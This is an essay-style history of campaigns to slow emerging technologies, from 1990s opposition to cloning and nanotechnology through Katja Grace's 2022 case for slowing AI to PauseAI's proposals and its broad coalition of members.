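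Human cloning brought the secular left into the opposition to biotechnology. In January 2002, while the Senate was considering a ban, Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends published a statement against cloning human embryos, either to produce a baby or for medical research. Its *Anti-Cloning Initiative* (2021) lists 64 signatories, among them Naomi Klein, Howard Zinn, a Greenpeace campaigner, the director of the Abortion Access Project, and Donna Haraway, who wrote *A Cyborg Manifesto*. The signatories argued that research cloning would create a market for human eggs and tempt women into risky hormone treatment and surgery. They also objected that companies had patented cloned embryos, and feared a commercial form of eugenics.

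Rifkin himself described the alliance in *Fusion Biopolitics*, published in The Nation, which puts the number of signatories at 67. Conservatives wanted to protect the unborn, while the left wanted to stop companies from manufacturing children to order. He thought both groups believed in the intrinsic value of life and rejected a purely utilitarian view of biotechnology. He also admitted that neither was entirely comfortable with the alliance.

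Some conservatives had already warned against Rifkin. In *Cloning Politics Makes for Strange Bedfellows* (1998), the National Center for Public Policy Research feared that his "wholesale anti-technology, anti-capitalism agenda" would drown out legitimate moral concerns about cloning. It cited the theologian Ted Peters, who thought Rifkin treated nature as sacred, whereas scripture tells people to subdue the earth. On the left, a writer for the Center for Genetics and Society complained that the embryo dispute had forced campaigners onto a divisive secondary issue just as they were starting to mobilise against "techno-eugenics", an issue that could have united them.

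### The Kass council and its moratorium

President George W. Bush created a Council on Bioethics in November 2001, chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass. Its first report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), gives the fullest version of the argument from dignity. Every member opposed cloning to produce children. They worried that a cloned child would constantly be compared with the original, and that parents who chose a child's whole genetic makeup might come to see children as products rather than gifts. They also thought cloning would confuse family relations, since a father could be his son's twin.

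The council did not think better techniques would settle the safety question either. Most attempts to clone mammals had failed, and many of the animals born alive were deformed or disabled. Making human cloning safer would require experimenting on children, which the council considered unethical in itself. On that reasoning, nobody could ever ethically make cloning safe enough to permit.

Members disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. Seven wanted to allow it under regulation, arguing that it might help millions of people and that animal experiments could not replace it. Another seven wanted a ban and three wanted a moratorium, and these ten eventually agreed to recommend a four-year moratorium. Some of them believed the research could never be ethical and wanted time to keep making that case, while others wanted time to write regulations, after which the research might begin.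 The ten also allowed that Congress might renew the moratorium or make it permanent.

Safety researchers who worry about the end of an AI pause have this sort of arrangement in mind, though the council's majority was at least open about it. The report showed that some supporters of the four-year halt hoped it would never end.

### Joy's relinquishment and the replies

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the most famous call to give up whole fields of research in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000). He had enjoyed *Engines of Creation*, in which Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers" that could build almost anything cheaply from molecules, but had assumed that such machines were far off. In 1999 an acquaintance told him that molecular electronics had become practical. He then thought a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely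 within 20 years, but this forecast proved wrong.

Joy most feared that an engineered germ, a molecular machine or a robot that could copy itself might spread out of control. People could make one without the rare materials that a nuclear bomb requires, and companies would develop these technologies for profit, outside the secret government laboratories that had built earlier weapons. He rejected two other responses, escaping into space and building Drexler's proposed shield of defensive machines to protect the biosphere. People who fled might take the danger with them, and the shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself.

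That left "relinquishment", which Joy defined as limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unconditionally, which the 1972 biological weapons treaty and the 1993 chemical weapons treaty had built on. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check for commercial technologies and would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and trade secrets, and scientists willing to report their colleagues. Joy also wanted people to find outlets for their creativity "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth", so he combined an argument about extinction with a broader unease about technological society.

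The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had introduced Joy to some of these dangers and still took them seriously. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that he and Joy differed only over how much technology to give up. Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to give up all modern technology, while Joy wanted to give up entire fields. Kurzweil favoured a "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular designs. He endorsed a guideline proposed by Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that could replicate in the natural environment, and Ralph Merkle's idea of requiring replicating machines to get their instructions from a secure central server.

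Kurzweil thought nobody could stop nanotechnology as a field, because miniaturisation in many industries was leading to it. He argued that a ban would push the work underground, leave it to terrorists, and deny treatments to people with cancer. PauseAI's demand covers much less than the fields Joy listed, but it goes further than Kurzweil's exclusion of particular designs.

Max More was more hostile to relinquishment, calling it unworkable and "ethically appalling" in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, and that a partial version would disarm responsible developers while leaving the technology to everyone else. He wanted open societies to develop the technology faster and build defences. He also described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that was already happening, one person at a time.

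More did mention the danger of runaway superintelligence, and wanted people to think harder about limiting it, but he remarked that AI seemed to get further away with every advance. He disagreed with Joy more deeply about values, writing that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above mere survival. Transhumanists who later supported a pause on AI could not have accepted that ranking.

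Nick Bostrom discussed these questions with Joy and thanked him in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up the ones that protect against them. In the paper, he saw a strong initial case for pursuing protective technologies "as vigorously as possible", partly because some would make regulation easier to enforce. He also thought nanotechnology might need a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons did.

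Bostrom's proposal gave transhumanists a way to oppose one technology without joining people who opposed technology in general, but it is hard to apply. Someone has to judge in advance which technologies are protective, and Joy had already argued that Drexler's shield would be about as dangerous as the machines it was meant to stop. Slowing dangerous technologies also requires much of the international cooperation that More thought impossible.

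### The ETC Group's call for a moratorium on nanotechnology

In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had earlier campaigned against GM crops, published *The Big Down*, an 80-page report on nanotechnology. The report asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, whose effects on health nobody had properly studied. It also opposed any work on molecular manufacturing, "even in the laboratory", until society had understood and assessed the technology. The group hoped to unite campaigners who worked on toxic chemicals, workers' rights, disability rights, farming and nuclear power.

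The ETC Group was mainly concerned with who would own nanotechnology and who would benefit from it, since it believed that earlier industrial revolutions had at first made the poor poorer. Popular coverage tended to dwell on "grey goo", the idea that replicating machines might consume the living world. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) says that only four pages of the group's report dealt with molecular manufacturing. The group answered the charge of Luddism by arguing that powerful elites also use social controls, to impose new technologies on everyone else.

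That April, ETC Group (2003) also objected that regulators did not test the nanoparticles already used in sunscreens if they had approved the same substance in larger particles. A person could want this specific gap in safety testing closed without having any view on capitalism or the future of humanity.

Pro-technology critics tended to argue against a broader demand. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* accused Pat Mooney, the group's director, of wanting a "comprehensive" moratorium that would delay technologies he thought could end hunger and disease. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which took the dangers of molecular manufacturing seriously, also thought the group had gone too far. In Nanotechnology Now, it warned that a global shutdown would drive research underground and create an unstable black market.

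The ETC Group based its demands on the precautionary principle, which it took to mean that a technology's promoters must bear the burden of proof. Max More drafted his alternative, the proactionary principle, after the Extropy Institute's online conference in February 2004. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) welcomed it as an answer to "anti-biotech, luddite groups". More's principle asks people to judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception, keep restrictions proportionate, and count the benefits that would be lost to a restriction.

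Econlib (2007) praised two of the principle's rules that bear directly on AI. One is to treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones. The other is to give "known and proven threats" priority over hypothetical risks. The second rule is sensible enough for a new food additive, but it would have put extinction from superintelligence near the bottom of the list, since nobody can prove such a threat before it happens.

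### What the campaigns achieved

The campaign against gene patents soon faded. BioCentury's *No aiding and abetting* (1995) called it a "small flare-up" that politicians had hardly noticed, and reported that the industry's lobby had decided to leave it alone. BioCentury's *Rifkin weaves a new tangled web* (1996) reported that neither the legislation nor the church activity the organisers had promised had appeared. The Supreme Court did rule in 2013 that companies cannot patent naturally occurring DNA, on grounds close to Carder's remark about oxygen, but other people had brought the case.

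Opponents of cloning came closer to a law. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in July 2001, six months before Rifkin's left-wing signatories announced their support. Rival bills then stalled in the Senate, as the Progress Educational Trust's *US panel recommends therapeutic cloning moratorium* reported, and no federal ban followed. Bush, acting alone, did restrict research in August 2001 by limiting federal money for embryonic stem cell work to existing cell lines. Religious conservatives, with an ally in the White House, therefore got more than the broader coalition did.

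The ETC Group did not get its moratorium from the American government either. In December 2003 Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years.

Transhumanists were partly right about what their opponents wanted. Rifkin had fought biotechnology on many fronts, and the ETC Group proposed an international convention to evaluate new technologies in general. But these opponents' allies did not necessarily share their broader aims, so an alliance formed around one narrow demand was poorly suited to pursuing a wider one. The clergy of 1995 accepted genetic engineering as a way to make medicines, and Rifkin wrote that few people on the left, if any, opposed research on adult stem cells.

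These campaigns are therefore only weak evidence that mixed coalitions restrict useful technology broadly, as people later feared. Europe's moratorium on GM crops is much stronger evidence. The American cases also don't show whether a temporary pause would become permanent. Congress never enacted the Kass council's four-year moratorium, so the disagreement between council members who wanted it to expire and those who wanted to extend it was never settled.

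## Why safety researchers avoided campaigning for a slowdown until 2022

Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies in 2002, and by about 2003 Yudkowsky was convinced that a carelessly designed superintelligence would kill everyone. For nearly two decades afterwards, very few people who shared this fear tried to slow AI down. Many worked on alignment, the technical problem of getting an advanced AI to do what people want, and some started AI companies.

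In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts thought safety researchers were wrong to avoid campaigning for a slowdown. She joked that they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, yet dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. Not speeding AI up was a popular position, but actively slowing it was close to taboo. Grace had argued with people about this for months and collected their reasons for not trying, though she warned that she knew only her own part of a large community.

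### The fear of being called a Luddite

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who had warned that AI might destroy humanity. ITIF uses the term "Luddite" for anyone who "seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015). The alarmists won 27 per cent of a public vote (ITIF, 2016), beating nine other nominees, including campaigners against killer robots and the Center for Food Safety, which opposed GM food.

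The best-known winners of ITIF's Luddite Award were Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, admitted that neither man was a Luddite and that hardly anyone had invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he thought they had given "aid and comfort" to neo-Luddites and might frighten away funding. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the whole exercise "dumb" and noted that ITIF had given its main award the year before to the American states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Atkinson objected even to warnings about AI, so a researcher who asked for a halt could expect harsher criticism.

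Safety researchers had more reason to care what their colleagues thought than what a think tank said in a press release, which probably put few of them off. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued that trying to slow research through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought it would also backfire, by making AI researchers see safety researchers as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Europe's moratorium on GM crops counts against his prediction that regulation would fail. His worry about AI researchers' reaction is harder to dismiss, because the safety field depended on them.

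Grace noticed that being even superficially on the side of Luddism was also painful for people who deeply appreciated what technology had done for humanity.

### Friends at the AI companies

In August 2022 Scott Alexander published "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one friendly community and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety was like this because safety advocates had founded the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to protect the world from dangerous AI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to be even more careful, and most of the $580 million they raised came from effective altruists and rationalists (the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing).

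Many safety researchers also avoided publicity because they feared that attention might start a race to build superintelligence. Transformer doesn't consider this fear paranoid, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers, *Superintelligence*, helped motivate OpenAI's founding.

Alexander called the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim" and explained that a campaign against them would have had real drawbacks. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Students and academics, who supplied most of the field's recruits, were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but a campaign might lead them to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Shaming would mostly hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most susceptible to it, and would give the lead to companies less concerned with safety, such as Facebook.

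He considered an alliance much like the later pause coalition. He expected AI to alarm many more people before it became an existential risk, and thought safety advocates might then ally with unions, anti-technology conservatives, civil libertarians and people worried about unfair algorithms. He also imagined rules that would let only three big companies research advanced AI, and make them do it slowly. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated that idea, but he would accept it if nothing else worked.

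Some readers took this as a case against slowing AI and cited Alexander as an authority. According to Scene Wiki's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, he replied in September 2022 that he had meant to survey opinions rather than defend one. In March 2023 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* that he was not against slowing AI.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, AI Impacts' reply to Alexander, suggests that safety researchers and the people building AI shared goals as well as friendships. Both groups mostly agreed that humanity should aim for a technological utopia, and that human-level AI (AGI) was the best tool for getting there. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to make AGI safe. Safety researchers therefore resembled environmentalists who want cleaner coal and safer pipelines. AI Impacts wanted more people to act like advocates of alternative energy, pursuing space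 travel, long life and cures for disease without assuming that any of it required AGI.

If that is right, many safety researchers had more in common with OpenAI's staff than with degrowth campaigners, so joining a pause coalition meant siding with people whose idea of a good future was much further from their own.

### The belief that someone would build it anyway

Kurzweil had argued in 2000 that nobody could stop nanotechnology, and many people thought the same about AI. Bostrom's book includes a careful version of this idea, the technological completion conjecture, which says that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so it allows long delays. Grace notes that Bostrom seems to reject the cruder view that blocking research is pointless.

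Yudkowsky expected any delay to be short. In passages that Grace quotes, he argued that suitable chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, so within two years of one company gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Alexander asked his readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he acknowledged that the real delay might be thirty years, which could be long enough to solve alignment. He thought an agreement with China sounded "really hard", but when AI policy researchers asked whether it was harder than alignment, he conceded that it might not be.

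He later disputed the idea that AI development is a race in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argued that if AI is only as important as electricity, winning matters little, since Edison got rich but the balance of power stayed the same. This argument does not apply to superintelligence, which might matter far more than electricity. In May 2026 China agreed to AI talks with the United States, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead, which suggests that the fear of losing a race still limits what governments will discuss.

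### The hope for what AI might bring

Many safety researchers badly wanted the technology they feared. A safe superintelligence might cure ageing, and Grace pointed out that a delay of a few decades would do later generations little harm but could mean that everyone now alive died just before the cure. She listed this among the less altruistic motives for ignoring a slowdown.

Some people gave altruistic reasons against slowing AI down. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten worried less about a misaligned AI killing him between 2030 and 2060 than about dying of old age between 2060 and 2080 because companies had proceeded very cautiously. Death from old age, he reasoned, would happen by default. He supported more safety research, but because about 60 million people die each year, he thought a "Luddite" brake on AI had "a high bar to clear".

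This reasoning gives very little weight to people who would never be born after an extinction, as the commenter acknowledged. Someone who thinks of existential risk as the loss of humanity's whole future will reject it for that reason. Another argument for speed did count the future. In 2015 Nick Beckstead suggested that advanced AI might protect humanity from other catastrophes, so getting it sooner could reduce the total risk. As of 2022, Grace had not heard that argument recently.

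### Grace's reply

Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022. She was only tentatively in favour of slowing AI, and mainly wanted people to stop dismissing the idea.

To show that restraint is ordinary, she listed valuable technologies that people had held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, GM food, geoengineering and human cloning. Many countries avoided cloning and genetically modifying humans without an explicit agreement. She also included vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her list is good evidence that societies can slow a valuable technology. It is also uncomfortable for a pro-technology campaigner, because some of this caution probably led to a great many deaths.

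Grace also doubted that AI was really an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building always pays. She then added a 50 per cent chance that any building destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. The expected results are:

- If neither player builds, both end up with zero.
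- If one builds alone, the builder expects to lose one unit, because an even chance of gaining ten cancels an even chance of losing ten and only the building cost remains. The other player loses ten whatever happens.
- If both build, each expects to lose six units: one for building and five for the risk.

Each player should now do whatever the other does. With the same payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and never better if it is above 90 per cent. Grace invented the payoffs, so these thresholds can't guide decisions about real AI. But in the model, the decision to race depends on how dangerous the players think AI is, so convincing a rival of the danger could be enough to end the race.

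She thought it unfair to describe a call for caution as a betrayal of AI researchers. In surveys, the median researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, so many researchers presumably had their own reasons to go slowly. Safety researchers also did not have to do the campaigning themselves, because many people outside the field had a stake in the outcome and no friendships at DeepMind to put at risk.

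She answered the charge of Luddism by arguing that technologies differ in quality, and that a good future should include the excellent ones and leave out the terrible ones. If AGI will probably destroy the world, she argued, leaving it out is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. She added that narrower kinds of AI might do a lot for medicine and longevity without the danger. This argument should satisfy anyone who already thinks extinction is likely, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand will still see her as an opponent of a very promising technology.

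Grace's most important argument for an alliance was a reply to people who feared that ignorant regulators and a confused public would restrict the wrong things. She wrote that "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". Breaking a car takes much less knowledge than making it run, and ill-informed rules often slow industries down, mostly by accident. Opponents of genetic engineering held it back without understanding it. She tentatively expected that broad, badly aimed opposition to things related to AI would slow AI too.

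On this view, a campaign can use allies whose reasons are mistaken, but allies who can't tell dangerous technologies from useful ones will block both. The effect on frontier AI is also less certain than in the comparison with a car. If a rule made very large training runs expensive, researchers might work harder on efficient methods. Grace spent only a few lines on the fear that a halt would never end, which sounded so "wild" to her that she suspected she was missing the reasoning. One reason for that fear is what happened to GM crops in Europe, and her own list included GM food.

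### Arguments that prove too much

A later review of Grace's essay on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, describes a large shift towards slowing AI around the time she published it. The reviewer, apparently Oliver Habryka, whom Grace had thanked for his help, considered the essay among the most important posts of 2022. The shift was incomplete, however. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* complains of surprisingly little open discussion and a tendency to treat those who spoke up as "fringe" or "radical".

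The reviewer agreed with most of what Grace had written but disliked the arguments that were winning people over. He thought technological progress had been the main reason for humanity's success, and that this created a very strong presumption against stopping almost any technology. He could accept an exception for a danger on the scale of extinction. But other people were objecting that AI takes jobs, violates copyright, spreads disinformation and destroys traditional models of romantic relationships. He thought anyone who accepted these as reasons to stop AI would also have to oppose a huge part of technological progress.

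He still thought allying with such people was probably right, but he thought it was hard to belong to an alliance without confusing its beliefs with one's own, and he felt that temptation himself.

An argument proves too much if its reasoning also leads to conclusions that its supporters would reject. The table applies each objection to three familiar technologies and to engineered pathogens, which are germs altered to be deadlier or more contagious. "Yes" means the objection would have been a reason to stop that technology.

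| Objection | Looms | Printing press | Search engines | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes people's jobs | Yes: hand weavers | Yes: scribes | Yes: some library and directory work | No |
| It copies work without permission | Barely: copied patterns | Yes: pirated books | Yes: stored copies of web pages | No |
| It upsets traditional relationships | Yes: factory work drew people away from home | Somewhat: novels about forbidden love | Yes: easy access to pornography | No |
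| It spreads disinformation | No | Yes: false pamphlets | Yes: false web pages | No |
| It could kill everyone | No | No | No | Possibly |

Each of the four objections that bothered the reviewer applies to at least two technologies that most people are glad to have, but not to the pathogens. Extinction is the only objection that singles out the pathogens. This supports his view that safety researchers should not adopt the other four as their own reasons for a halt.

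The objections still have some value. Governments responded to pirated books with copyright law rather than by banning printing presses, and an illustrator who wants payment for training data is asking for much the same thing. Taking work without permission can be a good reason to make companies pay even when it is a poor reason to ban a technology. The test also relies on looms having been worth the harm they caused, and the weavers who lost their living might well have disagreed. Grace wondered in a footnote whether the original Luddites had been wrong to want to avoid the machines.

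The row on extinction also seems oversimplified. We can easily see how an engineered germ could kill a vast number of people, but the danger from superintelligence is disputed. If any conceivable route to extinction were enough to condemn a technology, a critic could condemn the printing press for spreading the knowledge that led to nuclear weapons.

An ally could answer that AI differs from older technologies in scale or speed. Looms displaced particular trades while other kinds of work remained. If AI learned to do most office work within a few years, displaced workers would have far fewer other jobs to move to, especially if it could learn any new job as fast as they could. The same answer applies to the other objections. A search engine mostly sends readers to a writer's page, but a chatbot trained on that page can give them a substitute for it. A companion chatbot can take the place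 of a partner, which no loom or book could do. And a propagandist with a language model can send every reader a different message instead of printing one pamphlet for everyone.

In this form, the objections no longer apply to looms or printing presses, but they are harder to establish. Everyone can see that AI takes some jobs. An ally who claims that it will take them faster than people can adapt is making a forecast and has to support it with evidence. Even if the forecast is right, it may justify introducing AI into workplaces more slowly rather than halting training.

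The argument from jobs can also lead to the safety researchers' conclusion. Transformer describes loss of control over AI as a natural extension of job losses and concentrated power. If AI replaced people in all work, including running companies, armies and governments, they might be unable to regain control. This argument would not have applied to a loom, and allies who make it are worried about much the same thing as Grace. Allies who object only to job losses are making the argument that the reviewer rejected.

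## How PauseAI defined itself and who could join, 2023 to 2025

On 22 March 2023, three months after Grace asked people to stop dismissing the idea of slowing AI, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Institute asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

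The Institute gave several reasons for a pause and did not rank them. It worried about propaganda, about automating every job "including the fulfilling ones", and about nonhuman minds that might replace people. An illustrator and a researcher worried about extinction could therefore sign for different reasons. The Institute also tried to reassure people who liked technology by writing that it did not want to pause AI development in general, and that it looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. Its examples of earlier pauses might have reassured them less, because they included human cloning and changes to inherited genes, which many transhumanists had once defended.

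None of the leading companies paused.

### Two organisations with the same name

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. A year later it coordinated protests in thirteen countries. Its biggest protest up to mid-2025 was outside Google DeepMind's London office.

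Holly Elmore started separately in the United States. She had followed AI safety for about ten years through effective altruism, but she was an evolutionary biologist who worked on wild animal welfare. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she said that polls published around the time of the letter had changed her mind about campaigning. Safety researchers had always told her that the public would not understand the danger and that politicians would think the researchers were crazy, but the polls showed strong support for regulating AI. She expected others to start campaigning, but they were less keen than she had hoped, so she did it herself. At her first protest, 25 people gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company releasing its language models for anyone to download.

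Elmore found that many people in technology considered protest embarrassing, or "kind of the blue tribe thing", meaning something for the American left. They preferred to earn money or make a deal in private. Safety researchers could therefore fully agree with her demand and still dislike her use of protest to make it.

PauseAI US registered as a company in California on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI. Meindertsma's Dutch foundation registered on 13 February, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. When a donor asked how the two groups differed, Elmore replied from PauseAI US's account on the funding site Manifund that they were separate partly because her group lobbied and had to follow American lobbying law. She also thought her group was better run, but admitted she was biased. PauseAI US had three full-time employees, one of them a lobbyist. The international body, PauseAI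 Global, had no full-time employees and relied on volunteers, but had a larger online community.

The international PauseAI and PauseAI US shared a name and a demand, but each could choose which allies to seek and how. They were still cooperating in 2025, but in 2026 PauseAI withdrew its support for PauseAI US, according to the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

### What PauseAI would ban

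PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that it does not want to ban all AI. It would stop only the development of the largest general-purpose systems until people know how to build provably safe ones and have them under democratic control. Almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal.

The group's full proposal, in the version PauseAI (2024) published that October, gives numbers. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety was guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of these tests:

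- It has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- Its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would enforce the rules by tracking chips, inspecting data centres and encouraging whistleblowers.

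This ban is fairly narrow, but it widens over time. In early 2023 GPT-4 was the most capable model available. Free chatbots have since overtaken it, so a company training a new model as good as those would now need to guarantee its safety. Some other measures in the proposal are broader from the start. The agency would have to approve training runs above a certain size, and PauseAI's example is one billion parameters, smaller than the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

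PauseAI also wanted to ban training on copyrighted material. It argued that this would help with copyright problems and slow both the growth of inequality and progress towards superintelligence. For the longer term, it suggested considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods, enforced the way governments ban illegal pornography. It also suggested considering limits on improvements in computer hardware, including quantum computing.

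PauseAI's suggested limits on hardware and publication follow from its own reasoning. Training gets cheaper every year as chips and methods improve. If someone could eventually train a superintelligence on a home computer, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough, and governments would have to restrict either the hardware or the knowledge. Bill Joy reached a similar conclusion about nanotechnology in 2000, and transhumanists objected strongly. PauseAI presented these limits only as policies to consider, but they show that a campaign can become too broad even without anti-technology allies, because a long pause on one kind of AI may require controls on much ordinary computing.

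### Techno-optimists with one exception

PauseAI also answers people who suspect that its members are simply scared of new technology by saying that most of them are techno-optimists. It describes many as gadget lovers who work in AI development and had been excited about what AI could do for humanity, so they found it painful to accept that AI might be an existential risk. The group cites no survey, so its claim about most members is probably an impression, though it fits the history of people like Yudkowsky.

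The description has not stopped journalists from calling the group "anti-AI". One of the PauseAI supporters who complained to Transformer in November 2025 thought that lobbyists for big technology companies were usually the ones spreading the label. The following April, the headline of *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), a report for Fortune, called both organisations "anti-AI groups". Newspaper readers who see people protesting outside AI companies are unlikely to guess that the protesters favour technology in general.

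In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they are much more enthusiastic than the average person about technologies including nuclear power, genetic engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology and drug development. They say they are somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios, but they consider superintelligence a special case because other technologies do not think for themselves, plot to escape or build more powerful technology. They believe humanity might be able to build superintelligence safely with a lot more time.

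Yudkowsky and Soares's list includes several technologies that possible allies have tried to stop. An environmentalist who marched against reactors, or a campaigner who wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology, would have disagreed with them in nearly every earlier dispute. PauseAI's answer is easier for such a person to accept because it describes how most members feel about technology without asking anyone to agree, and it does not mention reactors or modified crops.

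### Elmore's argument that "technology" is not one thing

In *The "technology" bucket error*, written on 8 July 2023 and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 September, Elmore argued that a person's general attitude to technology should not decide what they think about AI. A bucket error, a term from Anna Salamon, means treating several separate things as if they were one. In Salamon's example, a girl who has misspelled a word runs away in tears, insisting that she can still be a writer, because she thinks writers must be able to spell.

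Elmore thought people made the same mistake about technology. A plough, a hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor are all technologies, but they do such different things that the record of technology as a whole can't show how AI will turn out. Someone could just as accurately call advanced AI a "weapon" or an "alien mind", and each label would lead to a different forecast. She recommended thinking about how a more intelligent being might harm people instead of reasoning from a category.

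Elmore criticised both sides of a pause coalition. She thought people who distrust technology take for granted how much older inventions have improved their lives, while people who trust it leave chemical weapons and nuclear bombs out of their list of successes, as if weapons were not technology. She believed that technological progress overall had done more good than harm so far.

Matthew Barnett, who regularly argues against pausing AI, agreed with most of this but defended a weaker rule, that people should presume a new technology is good until they have strong evidence against it. He compared this to the rule that lying is bad. Some lies are justified, but a person who remembers the rule will demand strong evidence before telling one. Barnett had not seen strong evidence against AI. He also suspected that many people are biased against whatever is new, while happily using what was new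 ten years ago. Another reader objected that nobody had an AGI to examine yet, so anyone who compared it to a weapon was assuming the conclusion.

Julian Hazell pointed out that Barnett's presumption and Elmore's demand were compatible. If AI had a 90 per cent chance of going wonderfully and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would fit the rule that technology is usually good, but the risk would still be far too high because a mistake on that scale would be hard to reverse.

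Elmore's argument answers people who dismiss the danger because earlier alarms were false. It provides no evidence that AI is dangerous, and she did not claim that it did. A commenter called jackva raised a political problem that the argument leaves unsolved. Favouring technology except for AI is unusual and fits no familiar ideology, so a campaign that required this position would have few members.

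### Joining for any reason

PauseAI US did not require it. While raising money for 2025, Elmore, in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, described her group as a coalition of people who wanted to pause frontier training "for whatever reason they may have". This is what a big tent means here: members have to agree on the demand, but they can have any reason for it. She listed the kinds of people who had joined:

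- people mainly motivated by existential risk
- artists who objected to abuse of their copyright and feared losing their jobs
- members of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, who wanted to protect their digital likenesses and be able to trace where media came from
- diplomats concerned with equality between rich and poor countries
- climate activists
- campaigners against deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people
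- people who did not want a Singularity to take away all meaningful human agency

Elmore and most leaders of the PauseAI groups mainly feared extinction. Elmore also worried that AI systems might become conscious, and thought a pause was the only safe course for their sake too.

She argued that the demand itself prevented conflict between these people. Nobody knew everything that could go wrong with more powerful AI, and a pause was one of the few measures that would help with nearly all of it. She thought the feud between AI ethics activists and people worried about extinction made little sense, because both would benefit if companies stopped building more powerful models they did not understand.

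In another comment, Elmore also welcomed people who did not want AI to transform their lives, even if the companies doing it thought that irrational. Many effective altruists would have called such reasons mistaken. Elmore still held effective altruist principles but wanted some distance from that community, partly because PauseAI was open to everyone.

Grace had thought that opponents with bad reasons might still be useful. Elmore went further and thought many of the other reasons were good. The policy did limit conduct. According to PauseAI, two activists founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law in protests.

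### The objection about image generators

In November 2024 a user called Eevee asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, "What are some criticisms of PauseAI?" Matrice Jacobine made the most direct attack on the coalition. Jacobine thought many people in PauseAI were trying to unite everyone who opposed work on AI, including "neo-Luddites", AI ethicists, environmentalists and copyright lobbyists. Because governments can regulate AI in many ways, Jacobine expected such a mixed group to end up pursuing policies that had little to do with existential risk, such as restrictions on image generators.

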